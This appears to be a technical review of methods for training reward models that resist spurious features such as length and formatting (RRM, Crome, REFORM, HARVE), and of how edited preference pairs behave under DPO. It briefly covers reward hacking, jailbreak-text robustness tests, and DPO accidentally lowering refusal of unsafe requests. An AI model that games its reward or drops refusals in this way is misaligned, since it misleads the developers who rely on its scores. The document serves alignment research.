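A developer has to know that a reward model prefers lists before training that preference away. The model may also give higher scores to features that nobody has thought to test, such as a stock opening sentence. Some researchers therefore edit the attributes that should matter, such as accuracy, without identifying the ones that shouldn't. An earlier method leaves the text unedited and changes only which prompt is paired with which response.

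### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the causes of a label into two. The contextual signal is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The artefact is whatever influences the choice regardless of the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock phrase. Their causal graph has an arrow from each to the label, and a good reward model would lack the arrow from the artefact. Ordinary preference pairs can't always show whether that arrow exists, because artefacts often correlate with quality.

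Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. RRM, short for robust reward model, adds pairs that can't be labeled correctly without the prompt. It shuffles the data set twice, so each prompt also gets the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts. Each prompt then has six responses, which form 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, one response belongs to the prompt, and it is labeled the winner even if it was originally the rejected one. In the other six, neither response belongs, and the label is a tie. For the sleep prompt, the short sleep answer would beat a long, well-formatted answer about tax returns, and the tax answer would tie with a poem about a goldfish.

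In the eight pairs with a winner, four of the winners and four of the losers are originally chosen responses, and the rest are originally rejected ones. A feature that is more common in originally chosen responses is therefore equally common among winners and losers, even if nobody has noticed it.

Liu and colleagues state that training on these pairs removes the causal link from the artefact to the label. Their proof relies on the rules for labelling the added pairs. But the original pairs stay in the training set, and in those pairs the artefact still predicts the label. The added pairs should make the reward model rely less on the artefact, but may not eliminate that reliance.

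Liu and colleagues began with about 700,000 pairs. They kept an added pair only if an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which gave 2.4 million pairs in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement in reasoning but not the drop.

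They also trained policies with DPO on each reward model's judgments. With RRM, answers averaged 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the ordinary reward model, and the length-adjusted win rate was 52.5% instead of 33.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, so the pairs with one on-topic response produced nearly all of the gain. In another test, they added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. Under best-of-N selection, RRM picked responses with this opening less often than the ordinary reward model did, although none of the added pairs targeted the phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a separate team, also found the borrowed responses effective.

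The tie rule treats some real faults as artefacts. Instructions for making a weapon are a bad answer to any question, but when they are off-topic, the rule would label them a tie with a harmless off-topic answer. The evidence on whether this does damage is mixed. RRM's safety score on RewardBench rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in the original experiments, but fell from 77.5% to 74.7% when another team trained it on different data.

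### How Crome edits quality and leaves style alone

A response on the wrong topic is easy to reject, so RRM's added pairs teach little about the difference between an accurate and an inaccurate answer to the same question. Crome, the method that a team led from Google DeepMind presents in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs for that purpose:

1. A language model, which the team calls the oracle, reads a prompt and its two responses and lists five attributes on which to judge an answer. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash.
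2. The oracle improves the rejected response on one attribute at a time, and worsens the chosen response on one attribute at a time. This gives ten new pairs, and the better version in each is the chosen response. A further prompt checks that each edit changed its target substantially and left the rest alone.
3. Pairs of responses, both original and edited, move to an unrelated question, where their label is a tie.
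4. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original pairs, scores the new ones. A new pair stays only if the predicted probability misses the label by more than 0.2, with a tie counting as 0.5. This shrinks the data from about 21 times the original size to 3.5 times.
5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the surviving new ones.

The loss adds the usual Bradley-Terry term to a term for ties:

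L = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ Σ ½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The first sum covers the original pairs and the quality edits. The second covers the ties, where d is the difference between the two scores, and the team set λ to 1. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would push tied scores apart if taken literally.)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The rejected one leaves this out and refers to a missing "Table 1". The oracle lists five qualities: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the chosen response less accurate, it writes that the gases "make the sky brighter". To make the rejected response more accurate, it adds that the gases trap heat and that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight.

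Suppose the baseline reward model scores the improved version 0.5 points above the original. It gives the correct label a probability of 62%, which is 38 points too low, so the filter keeps the pair, with a loss of 0.47. The same two texts are then paired with an unrelated question, such as one about serial ports. Both answers are now useless, so the probability should be 50%. If the model scores the improved version a full point higher, the probability is 73%, and the filter keeps this pair too. Its loss is 0.81, and training pushes that toward the minimum of 0.69, where the scores are equal. With a lead of 0.5, the probability would have been only 12 points off, and the filter would have dropped the pair. The filter therefore keeps only the ties in which the baseline model strongly prefers one useless answer to another, and these can expose a bias without anyone having to name it.

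The accuracy edit also lengthened the descriptions in the table from 49 words to 87 and dropped the reference to the missing table. Crome leaves the oracle to decide what counts as quality. The oracle's list includes format and conciseness, which other methods treat as spurious, though format belongs there in this case because the user asked for a table. When the team compared two oracles' lists on 50 prompts, an average of 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes matched. A real quality that the oracle overlooks has no edits of its own, so it may come to look irrelevant, as the number of children did in Joshi and He's experiments with edited verbs.

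### What Crome gained and lost

The team trained two types of reward model on UltraFeedback. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and picks one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, averaged over three training runs.

| | Pairwise: plain | Pairwise: RRM | Pairwise: Crome | Bradley-Terry: plain | Bradley-Terry: RRM | Bradley-Terry: Crome |
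| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

In the pairwise format, safety and reasoning account for 92% of Crome's 5.3-point lead over RRM. In the Bradley-Terry format, Crome scored lower than RRM on both kinds of chat. When the team started from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, Crome scored lower on both kinds of chat in both formats.

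Crome has larger losses on parts of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Its overall accuracy was the highest, at 63.6%, against 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the plain model. But on precise instruction-following it scored 31.9%, below RRM (37.5%) and the plain model (33.8%). On mathematics it scored 61.8%, again below RRM (66.1%) and the plain model (63.9%), so its gain in reasoning on the older benchmark doesn't extend to every reasoning test.

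reWordBench is a more direct test of unnamed biases. It alters RewardBench pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, such as adding typos, quotation marks or a web address. Its creators had not released it, so the Crome team rebuilt it from their description. Crome led RRM by 8 to 9 points on average, depending on the training runs, and did better on 21 of 23 alterations in the main comparison. The average is partly due to three alterations that add "jailbreak" text, meant to get around a model's safety training, where Crome gained between 28 and 51 points. The median gain was 5.6 points. Crome lost 31 points on an alteration that appends the losing computer program to the winning one and vice versa.

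Best-of-N selection tests how well the reward models judge new responses. GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM selected for the same prompts. With four candidates per prompt, Crome's selection won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. Ties were less common with 32 candidates, but Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner in both cases.

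On harmful prompts, selecting from more candidates led to more successful attacks with every reward model, though the increase was smallest with Crome. About 32% of attacks succeeded with two candidates. With 32 candidates, the share rose to 42.1% for the plain model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

The evidence on length is also mixed. On RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome scored 83.2%, against 67.7% for RRM. But a refusal is usually much shorter than a set of harmful instructions, so many of these pairs probably test safety. After DPO training, answers averaged 3,445 characters with Crome, only 4% shorter than the 3,572 with the plain reward model. Answers with RRM were the longest, at 3,774, so the shortening effect in the original RRM study did not recur. Crome did have the best length-adjusted win rate, at 59.9%,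 against 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the plain model.

### What the theorem assumes

The June 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem about the quality edits but not the ties. It assumes k quality attributes and ℓ spurious ones, each either present or absent. The true reward depends on a few quality attributes and two-way combinations of them. Each edit flips exactly one quality attribute and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, because quality attributes never cause spurious ones. The learner sees the exact difference in true reward instead of a label. It then finds the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit m edited pairs.

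Under these conditions, the error in the learned weights is at most a constant times

T × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where T is the total size of the true weights apart from the largest few. The number of spurious attributes enters only through a logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 1,000 would take only about 50% more pairs to keep the second term the same.

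However, the first term doesn't shrink with more data, and the constants in the proof are large. "The largest few" means fewer than k/80 weights, so with the five attributes that Crome lists for a prompt, T includes all the weights. The bound is then at least 4.5 times their total size. Setting every weight to zero would give a smaller error, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale.

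An edit that leaves length unchanged, like a length-matched pair, contains no evidence about the direct effect of length. The theorem's learner gives length a weight of zero only because it minimises the size of its weights, but a reward model may already favour length when training starts.

The assumption that quality doesn't affect spurious features fails in the paper's example, where more accurate descriptions were 78% longer. The version published at ICLR 2026 acknowledges that changing quality can also change spurious features, and gives this as the reason for adding ties. It leaves out the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

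### Does indifference on unrelated questions carry over?

The ties can correct this problem only if a reward model that ignores length in two useless answers also ignores it in two useful ones. Suppose a response's score is

relevance × quality + b × length.

On a question about serial ports, both global warming answers have a relevance of zero, so any gap between their scores comes from length. The tie pushes b toward zero, and the preference for length disappears on every question. But the score could also be

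relevance × (quality + b × length).

Both answers then score zero on the serial port question whatever b is, so the tie loss is already at its minimum. On the original question, the longer answer still gets its bonus. A neural network could learn either pattern. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the second, saying that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query", which means the model would still favor bullet points in relevant answers.

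The team's comparison of several kinds of tie offers some evidence. Paraphrase ties pair a response with a reworded version of itself. For content-aligned ties, the oracle rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its original style. Both kinds keep the original question. The table shows the difference from RRM in percentage points for pairwise models.

| Added to the original pairs | RewardBench | Hard chat only | reWordBench |
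| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality edits only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Quality edits and unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Quality edits and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Quality edits and content-aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Quality edits and an equal mix of unrelated-question and content-aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that every kind of tie beat the quality edits alone. On RewardBench, paraphrase and content-aligned ties did no better than the edits alone. On reWordBench, which measures resistance to irrelevant changes, ties on unrelated questions did slightly worse than no ties. Content-aligned ties, which train the model to treat the responses as equal on the question they actually answer, did best there.

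Ties on unrelated questions raised accuracy on hard chat by 7.7 points. Many of those test pairs compare a correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. A reward model that gave no credit for style when the content was irrelevant would do well on such pairs, but could still favour long answers among relevant ones. The results therefore fit the second formula better than the first, though differences of a point or so may be noise. A cleaner test would train the reward model with and without the unrelated questions, then compare its preferences between two relevant answers that differ only in length.

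### Causal design or borrowed knowledge?

The oracle needs knowledge of how global warming works to make an answer about it less accurate. Crome's gains could therefore come from the design of its pairs or from the oracle's knowledge. The team repeated the process with a weaker oracle, Gemma 3 27B, and again trained pairwise models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
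| Plain | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome, Gemma 3 27B as oracle | 85.2% | 67.9% |
| Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash as oracle | 87.8% | 73.1% |

With the weaker oracle, Crome still beat RRM, but its lead fell by half on RewardBench and by about 60% on reWordBench. It scored 68.8% on hard chat, below RRM's 72.0%. The oracle's ability matters, and even the weaker oracle had three times as many parameters as the reward model.

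The team also tested each oracle directly on RewardBench. Gemini scored 85.0%, and the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. Gemma scored 83.0%, and the reward model trained on its edits scored 85.2%. This suggests that the reward models did more than copy the oracles' verdicts. But they had also learned from UltraFeedback's labels, and the oracles judged without the lists of attributes they had written for Crome, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reward models' accuracy came from facts in the edits.

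Giving RRM 25% or 50% more data hardly changed its scores, so Crome's lead isn't due to the quantity of data. The lead did narrow with better data. With 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection, Crome averaged 90.4% on RewardBench and RRM averaged 88.6%.

The team tried to confirm that the quality attributes matter by editing five usually spurious ones instead, including emoji, length and formatting, and accuracy was much lower. This is unsurprising, since those edits can teach a reward model to score answers by their emoji, and it doesn't show that Crome works because each edit changes a single attribute. A more informative control would have the same oracle write better and worse answers without limiting each change to one attribute. If a reward model trained on those answers were as accurate, the causal design would contribute little to Crome's accuracy.

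### Searching for a reward model's own failures

Crome's filter depends on which mistakes a particular reward model makes, but its edits don't. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for those mistakes directly. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that has learned to write preferred responses. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks one that keeps the text fluent but gives it a low reward. The result should be a good response that the reward model scores badly. To find bad responses that score well, they use a policy trained on reversed labels and pick tokens that raise the reward.

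They do this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. If a new good response scores below the original rejected one, or a new bad response scores above the original chosen one, they add it to the training data with the correct label. They then retrain the reward model from scratch.

On Anthropic's HH data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM used 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the models on responses with padding, repetition, misspelled harmful words or capitalised ones. REFORM lost less accuracy than RRM on average, though not when words were capitalised. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and on a second data set from 68.8% to 67.0%. Each data set had 512 test pairs, so these declines amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

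The search doesn't require a list of good or bad attributes, but it does require a policy that writes good responses. If the policy and the reward model learned the same bias from the same data, the policy's "good" responses will share that bias and the search will miss it. Pathmanathan and Huang note that having people label the examples the search finds would help with this. They add that the method doesn't explain the failures it finds and can't find them all.

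### Changing the model and leaving the data alone

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* changes the reward model without adding pairs. A reward model normally turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, from which a final layer computes the score. The paper's method, CausalRM, splits that list into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second network has to rebuild the original list from both parts, so that neither part ends up holding no information. A third network is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while that part is trained to make the prediction fail.

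The paper reports more accurate reward models and better policies on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. It is unclear why the split should separate causes from correlations, since the only evidence about preferences is the original labels. If longer responses usually win, length helps predict the label, and the third network's training pushes information that predicts the label out of the non-causal part. That would leave length in the causal part, where it affects the score. The limit on information might remove length if it added little to the information about quality that the model already had. But in the earlier regression, where the model's measure of quality was noisy, length added a good deal.

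*HARVE* (2026) also changes the model without retraining it. The final layer computes the score by multiplying the internal numbers h by a set of weights w. Reward hacking means scoring well without being good. If one type of hacking shifts h in a direction d of length one, replacing w with w − (w·d)d stops that shift from affecting the score. The method removes several such directions at once and did better than fine-tuning in tests on eight reward models. However, it finds the directions using pairs of good and hacked responses for selected types of hacking, so somebody must recognise those types first.

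## Do small edits make better pairs for training the language model directly?

The edited pairs described so far were used to train reward models. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, which changes how likely the policy is to write each text. Even an accurately labeled pair can therefore make the policy worse.

### Revising the policy's own answers

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) to build pairs for this kind of training with fewer irrelevant differences between responses. The policy answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

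They built four data sets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model. In the table, overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. Gains are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% before this training.

| Data set | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best method |
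| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the policy's answer | The policy's answer | 43.1% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two answers from the policy | The worse one | 39.1% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers from other models | The worse one | 18.1% | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| Stronger preferred | A new answer from GPT-4 Turbo | The policy's answer | 24.4% | −5.00 | 2.45 |

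The last data set is a control. As in CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo produced every chosen response and the policy every rejected one, but GPT-4 Turbo answered from scratch instead of revising the policy's response. DPO on the revisions raised the policy's score slightly, while DPO on the new answers lowered it by 5 points. Training the policy to imitate the new answers gave the 2.45-point gain in the last column, so the answers themselves weren't bad. The drop came from training on the comparison, which is good evidence that uncontrolled differences between the chosen and rejected responses can hurt.

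The evidence that small edits beat ordinary pairs is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR's pairs did worse than on-policy judge pairs, which compare two of the policy's own answers and overlapped almost as much. CLAIR's gain of 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard required a different training method, and it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the same benchmark. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, against 5.35 for the on-policy judge. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the on-policy judge gained 7.63 points and CLAIR gained 5.08.

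### A small edit is not a single attribute

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked the reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. In their example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The policy's answer gives the number in Paris first as two, then as three. The revision corrects the first number, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and makes the answer longer, so the preference label applies to the padding as well as the correction.

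GPT-4 Turbo edited only the chosen responses, so its style also predicts the label. The policy appears to have learned more than correctness. Its answers were 966 characters longer on average after DPO on the revisions, but only 341 characters longer after DPO on the on-policy judge's pairs.

Having the same model write both responses avoids a difference in authorship. Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, generated one response from a plain prompt and another from the same prompt with a style instruction added. Training then treats both as answers to the plain prompt, so the policy learns to follow the instruction when it isn't in the prompt. The instruction determines which response is preferred, so no judge is needed.

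Butcher tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 pairs per experiment. In one experiment, the instruction was to leave names and places out of news summaries. Before this training, the model mentioned 4.37 of them per summary, or 1.25 when given the instruction. After training, it mentioned 0.20 without the instruction, and its score on a common-sense test hardly changed.

Results were worse with the abstract instruction to answer without bias. Using responses written under that instruction as the preferred ones in training pairs lowered the score on a bias benchmark from 61.7% to 59.4% and the common-sense score from 81.8% to 61.4%. Asking for subtly biased responses and using them as the rejected ones raised the bias benchmark score to 66.9%. Butcher suggests that models can produce some faults on request more easily than the corresponding virtues.

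Unlike CLAIR, this method specifies which attribute should differ and uses the same model to write both responses. But because the model writes each response from scratch, other parts of the text can change too. An instruction to omit names, for example, may also change a summary's length or level of detail.

### How DPO can lower the probability of both responses

DPO's loss depends on how much the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since training began:

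−log σ(β × [change in log π(chosen) − change in log π(rejected)]),

where π is the probability under the policy and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 10. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.37, although the policy is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen response.

This can happen when two responses share most of their tokens. Suppose the chosen response is "Take 5 mg with food" and the rejected one is "Take 50 mg with food". The word "Take" has no effect on the loss, because its probability is the same in both. Training makes "5" more likely and "50" less likely, as intended.

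The problem comes from the words "mg with food", which follow both numbers. The loss improves if these words become more likely after "5" than after "50", but the network represents the two contexts similarly, so a parameter that affects one usually affects the other. If the policy gives "50" a low probability, it may also predict the words that follow with less confidence, and the log-probability of a word predicted with less confidence is more sensitive to parameter changes.

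Suppose one parameter controls the choice of number and another controls the shared ending. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the chosen response minus its effect on the rejected one. With a step size of 0.1 and invented effects, the result is:

| Parameter | Effect on chosen | Effect on rejected | Change in parameter | Change in log π(chosen) | Change in log π(rejected) |
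| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Shared ending | +2 | +3 | −0.1 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The chosen response gains 0.20 on the rejected one, so the loss falls, but both become less likely.

In general, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the lists of effects in the second and third columns. A small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

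g₁ · (g₁ − g₂) = |g₁|² − g₁ · g₂.

This is negative whenever g₁ · g₂ is larger than |g₁|². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this link between the two responses gradient entanglement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm magnifies the effect of the rejected response, so lowering its probability can dominate training.

### Where the lost probability goes

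If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, but they found cases where it moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

The simplest experiment used one training prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and single-word responses. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

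Their analysis explains this with the vector that the model stores for each word. Training on this pair changes each word's score in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference is (−0.5, −1), so the inner products are −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The score for "No" rises relative to the score for "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains the most because "Never" expresses stronger negation than "No".

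The same thing happened with full responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request and always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied. But in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to make one refusal less likely relative to another. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

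According to Razin, Malladi and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024), who developed the variant DPO-Positive, had suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Edit distance did not predict which groups would cause displacement, but a measure based on the network's internal representations ranked the groups perfectly. This measure sums the representations across all positions in each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. It resembles the condition derived above with the sign reversed, so a higher score means more displacement.

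The test may underestimate the role of edit distance, since UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and few pairs are likely to be near copies. But it shows that displacement can occur without shared tokens, as two refusals can use different words and still have similar representations in the network.

### Remedies

Razin, Malladi and colleagues compared two remedies on the refusal data. The first added a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, an approach they associate with DPO-Positive. This prevented the fall in refusals. The second trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, which raised the refusal rate further. Most of these pairs contain one refusal and one harmful answer. The filter therefore selects pairs with clear differences, whereas CLAIR is designed to keep differences small.

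D'Oosterlinck and colleagues change the loss instead. With r as DPO's score for a response, their method APO-zero minimises

−σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)).

The first term improves only if the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start. They also tested APO-down, which makes both responses less likely but reduces the rejected one more. On the CLAIR pairs, the best checkpoint gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and 0.55 with DPO, but lost 1.05 with APO-down. The pairs were the same each time, so the result suggests that CLAIR needs a loss that raises the probability of the revision.

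Raising the likelihood of the chosen responses isn't always right. In the off-policy data, a model weaker than the policy wrote about 80% of the chosen responses, and APO-down gave the best result. There is little reason to make the chosen responses more likely when the policy already writes better ones.

### Learning the words instead of the attribute

Since DPO gives every response a score, the trained policy can also act as a reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones, which compute a score from the model's internal representation of a response. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same pairs with the same loss.

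In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

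The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, it can make "Absolutely" less likely, although the two mean much the same. An explicit model's scores don't have this constraint, so if it represents "Yes" and "Absolutely" similarly, raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

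The difference was smaller in realistic tests. When trained on UltraFeedback, implicit models tended to be less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses but did about as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin, Lin and colleagues also rule out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about routes through a graph, an implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, though it could not produce any.

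None of these experiments used small edits, but the result is a reason for caution. If a reviser always expresses uncertainty by inserting "it is possible that", DPO may teach the policy that phrase and make other ways of expressing uncertainty less likely. Edits that express the same attribute in varied wording should reduce this risk.

### The case for large differences

Delta learning doesn't require the two responses in a pair to have similar wording. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if it already writes better responses than both.

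They first tested this with bold section headings. Their model initially averaged 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it barely changed, at 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings, far beyond the number in any chosen response. Similarly, Butcher's model mentioned fewer names after training than when it was told to omit them. DPO can therefore exaggerate any consistent difference, including one the developer didn't intend.

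Geng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs of answers from two smaller models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The policy's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on a data set that relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge gave an average of 63.0.

Geng and colleagues repeated this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A larger average gap in quality generally gave a better policy, but gains levelled off beyond a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Two pairings made the policy worse, both with the 72-billion-parameter model's responses chosen, over those of the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. They suspect that the policy was learning to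 avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

*Olmo 3* reaches a similar conclusion after finding that newer, stronger models did not improve its preference data. The table gives the policy's average over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo | 55.5 |
| Answers from newer models, judged by GPT | 55.4 |
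| The same, with weaker models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

The fifth row is especially informative because only the choice of rejected response changed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that a bigger contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. That argument can't easily explain a gain of 1.1 points from worse rejected responses, though a gain of this size on one training run could be partly chance.

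### Can both be right?

*Olmo 3* cites CLAIR in support of high contrast but uses the term to mean a large difference in quality, whereas CLAIR looks for pairs with few irrelevant differences. A pair can have both properties, as when a response with five serious errors is otherwise identical to the correct version.

Olmo 3 moved partway toward such pairs by limiting the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. After DPO, the policy wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics, but after reinforcement learning it was better than a policy trained without the limit. The paper conjectures that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available per answer during reinforcement learning.

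*DCRM* (2025) scores each pair by dividing the chosen response's measured advantage in quality by the distance between the two responses, both in wording and in probability under the starting model. Halving the distance therefore raises the score as much as doubling the advantage. The advantage is measured with a reward model, so a reward model that favours length would raise the scores of pairs whose chosen responses are padded.

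Even an ideal pair by this standard could cause displacement. The network would represent the correct answer and its copy with five errors similarly, and that similarity entangles their gradients. This may be why CLAIR did so much better with APO-zero than with DPO. Because of this entanglement, a developer also has to consider the loss function when choosing the size of an edit.

Existing experiments don't fully separate the effect of the quality gap from the effect of other differences between the answers. CLAIR's control comes closest, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not hold quality fixed, so GPT-4 Turbo's new answers may have been better or worse than its revisions. The control's result is also hard to reconcile with delta learning, whose pairs differ in just as many uncontrolled ways and still help. One possible reason is that the control always uses the policy's own answers as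 the rejected ones, while most delta-learning pairs come from other models. The CLAIR study also trained for 18 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with one for Olmo 3, whose developers found that too much preference training hurts.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) held the two generators fixed and selected pairs by quality gap. From 16,500 pairs of mathematical solutions, they kept the 5,000 with the largest gaps on one aspect of reasoning, as rated by a language model. Training on these pairs gave accuracy on hard mathematics within 0.65 points of the 60% from the full set. Selection was most reliable when based on whether each step followed from the last. This suggests that pairs with a large gap carry most of the useful information, but they may also differ more in length and style.

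In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used solutions from a single model and varied whether the chosen and rejected ones reached the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four combinations, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But reversing the labels removed the gains in Geng and colleagues' experiments, so it is odd that accuracy still rose here. Training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the improvement depends on the labels.

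A direct test would independently vary how wrong the rejected answer is and how closely its wording matches the correct one. A researcher could create the rejected answers by adding either one minor error or several serious ones to correct answers. In half of the pairs, a model would then paraphrase both answers separately, adding differences in wording that don't predict the label. If paraphrasing made the trained policy worse both when the rejected answers had one minor error and when they had several serious ones, small edits would have an advantage that doesn't depend on how wrong the rejected answer is. If paraphrasing made the policy better under DPO but not under APO-zero, it would probably be because less similar responses cause less displacement.
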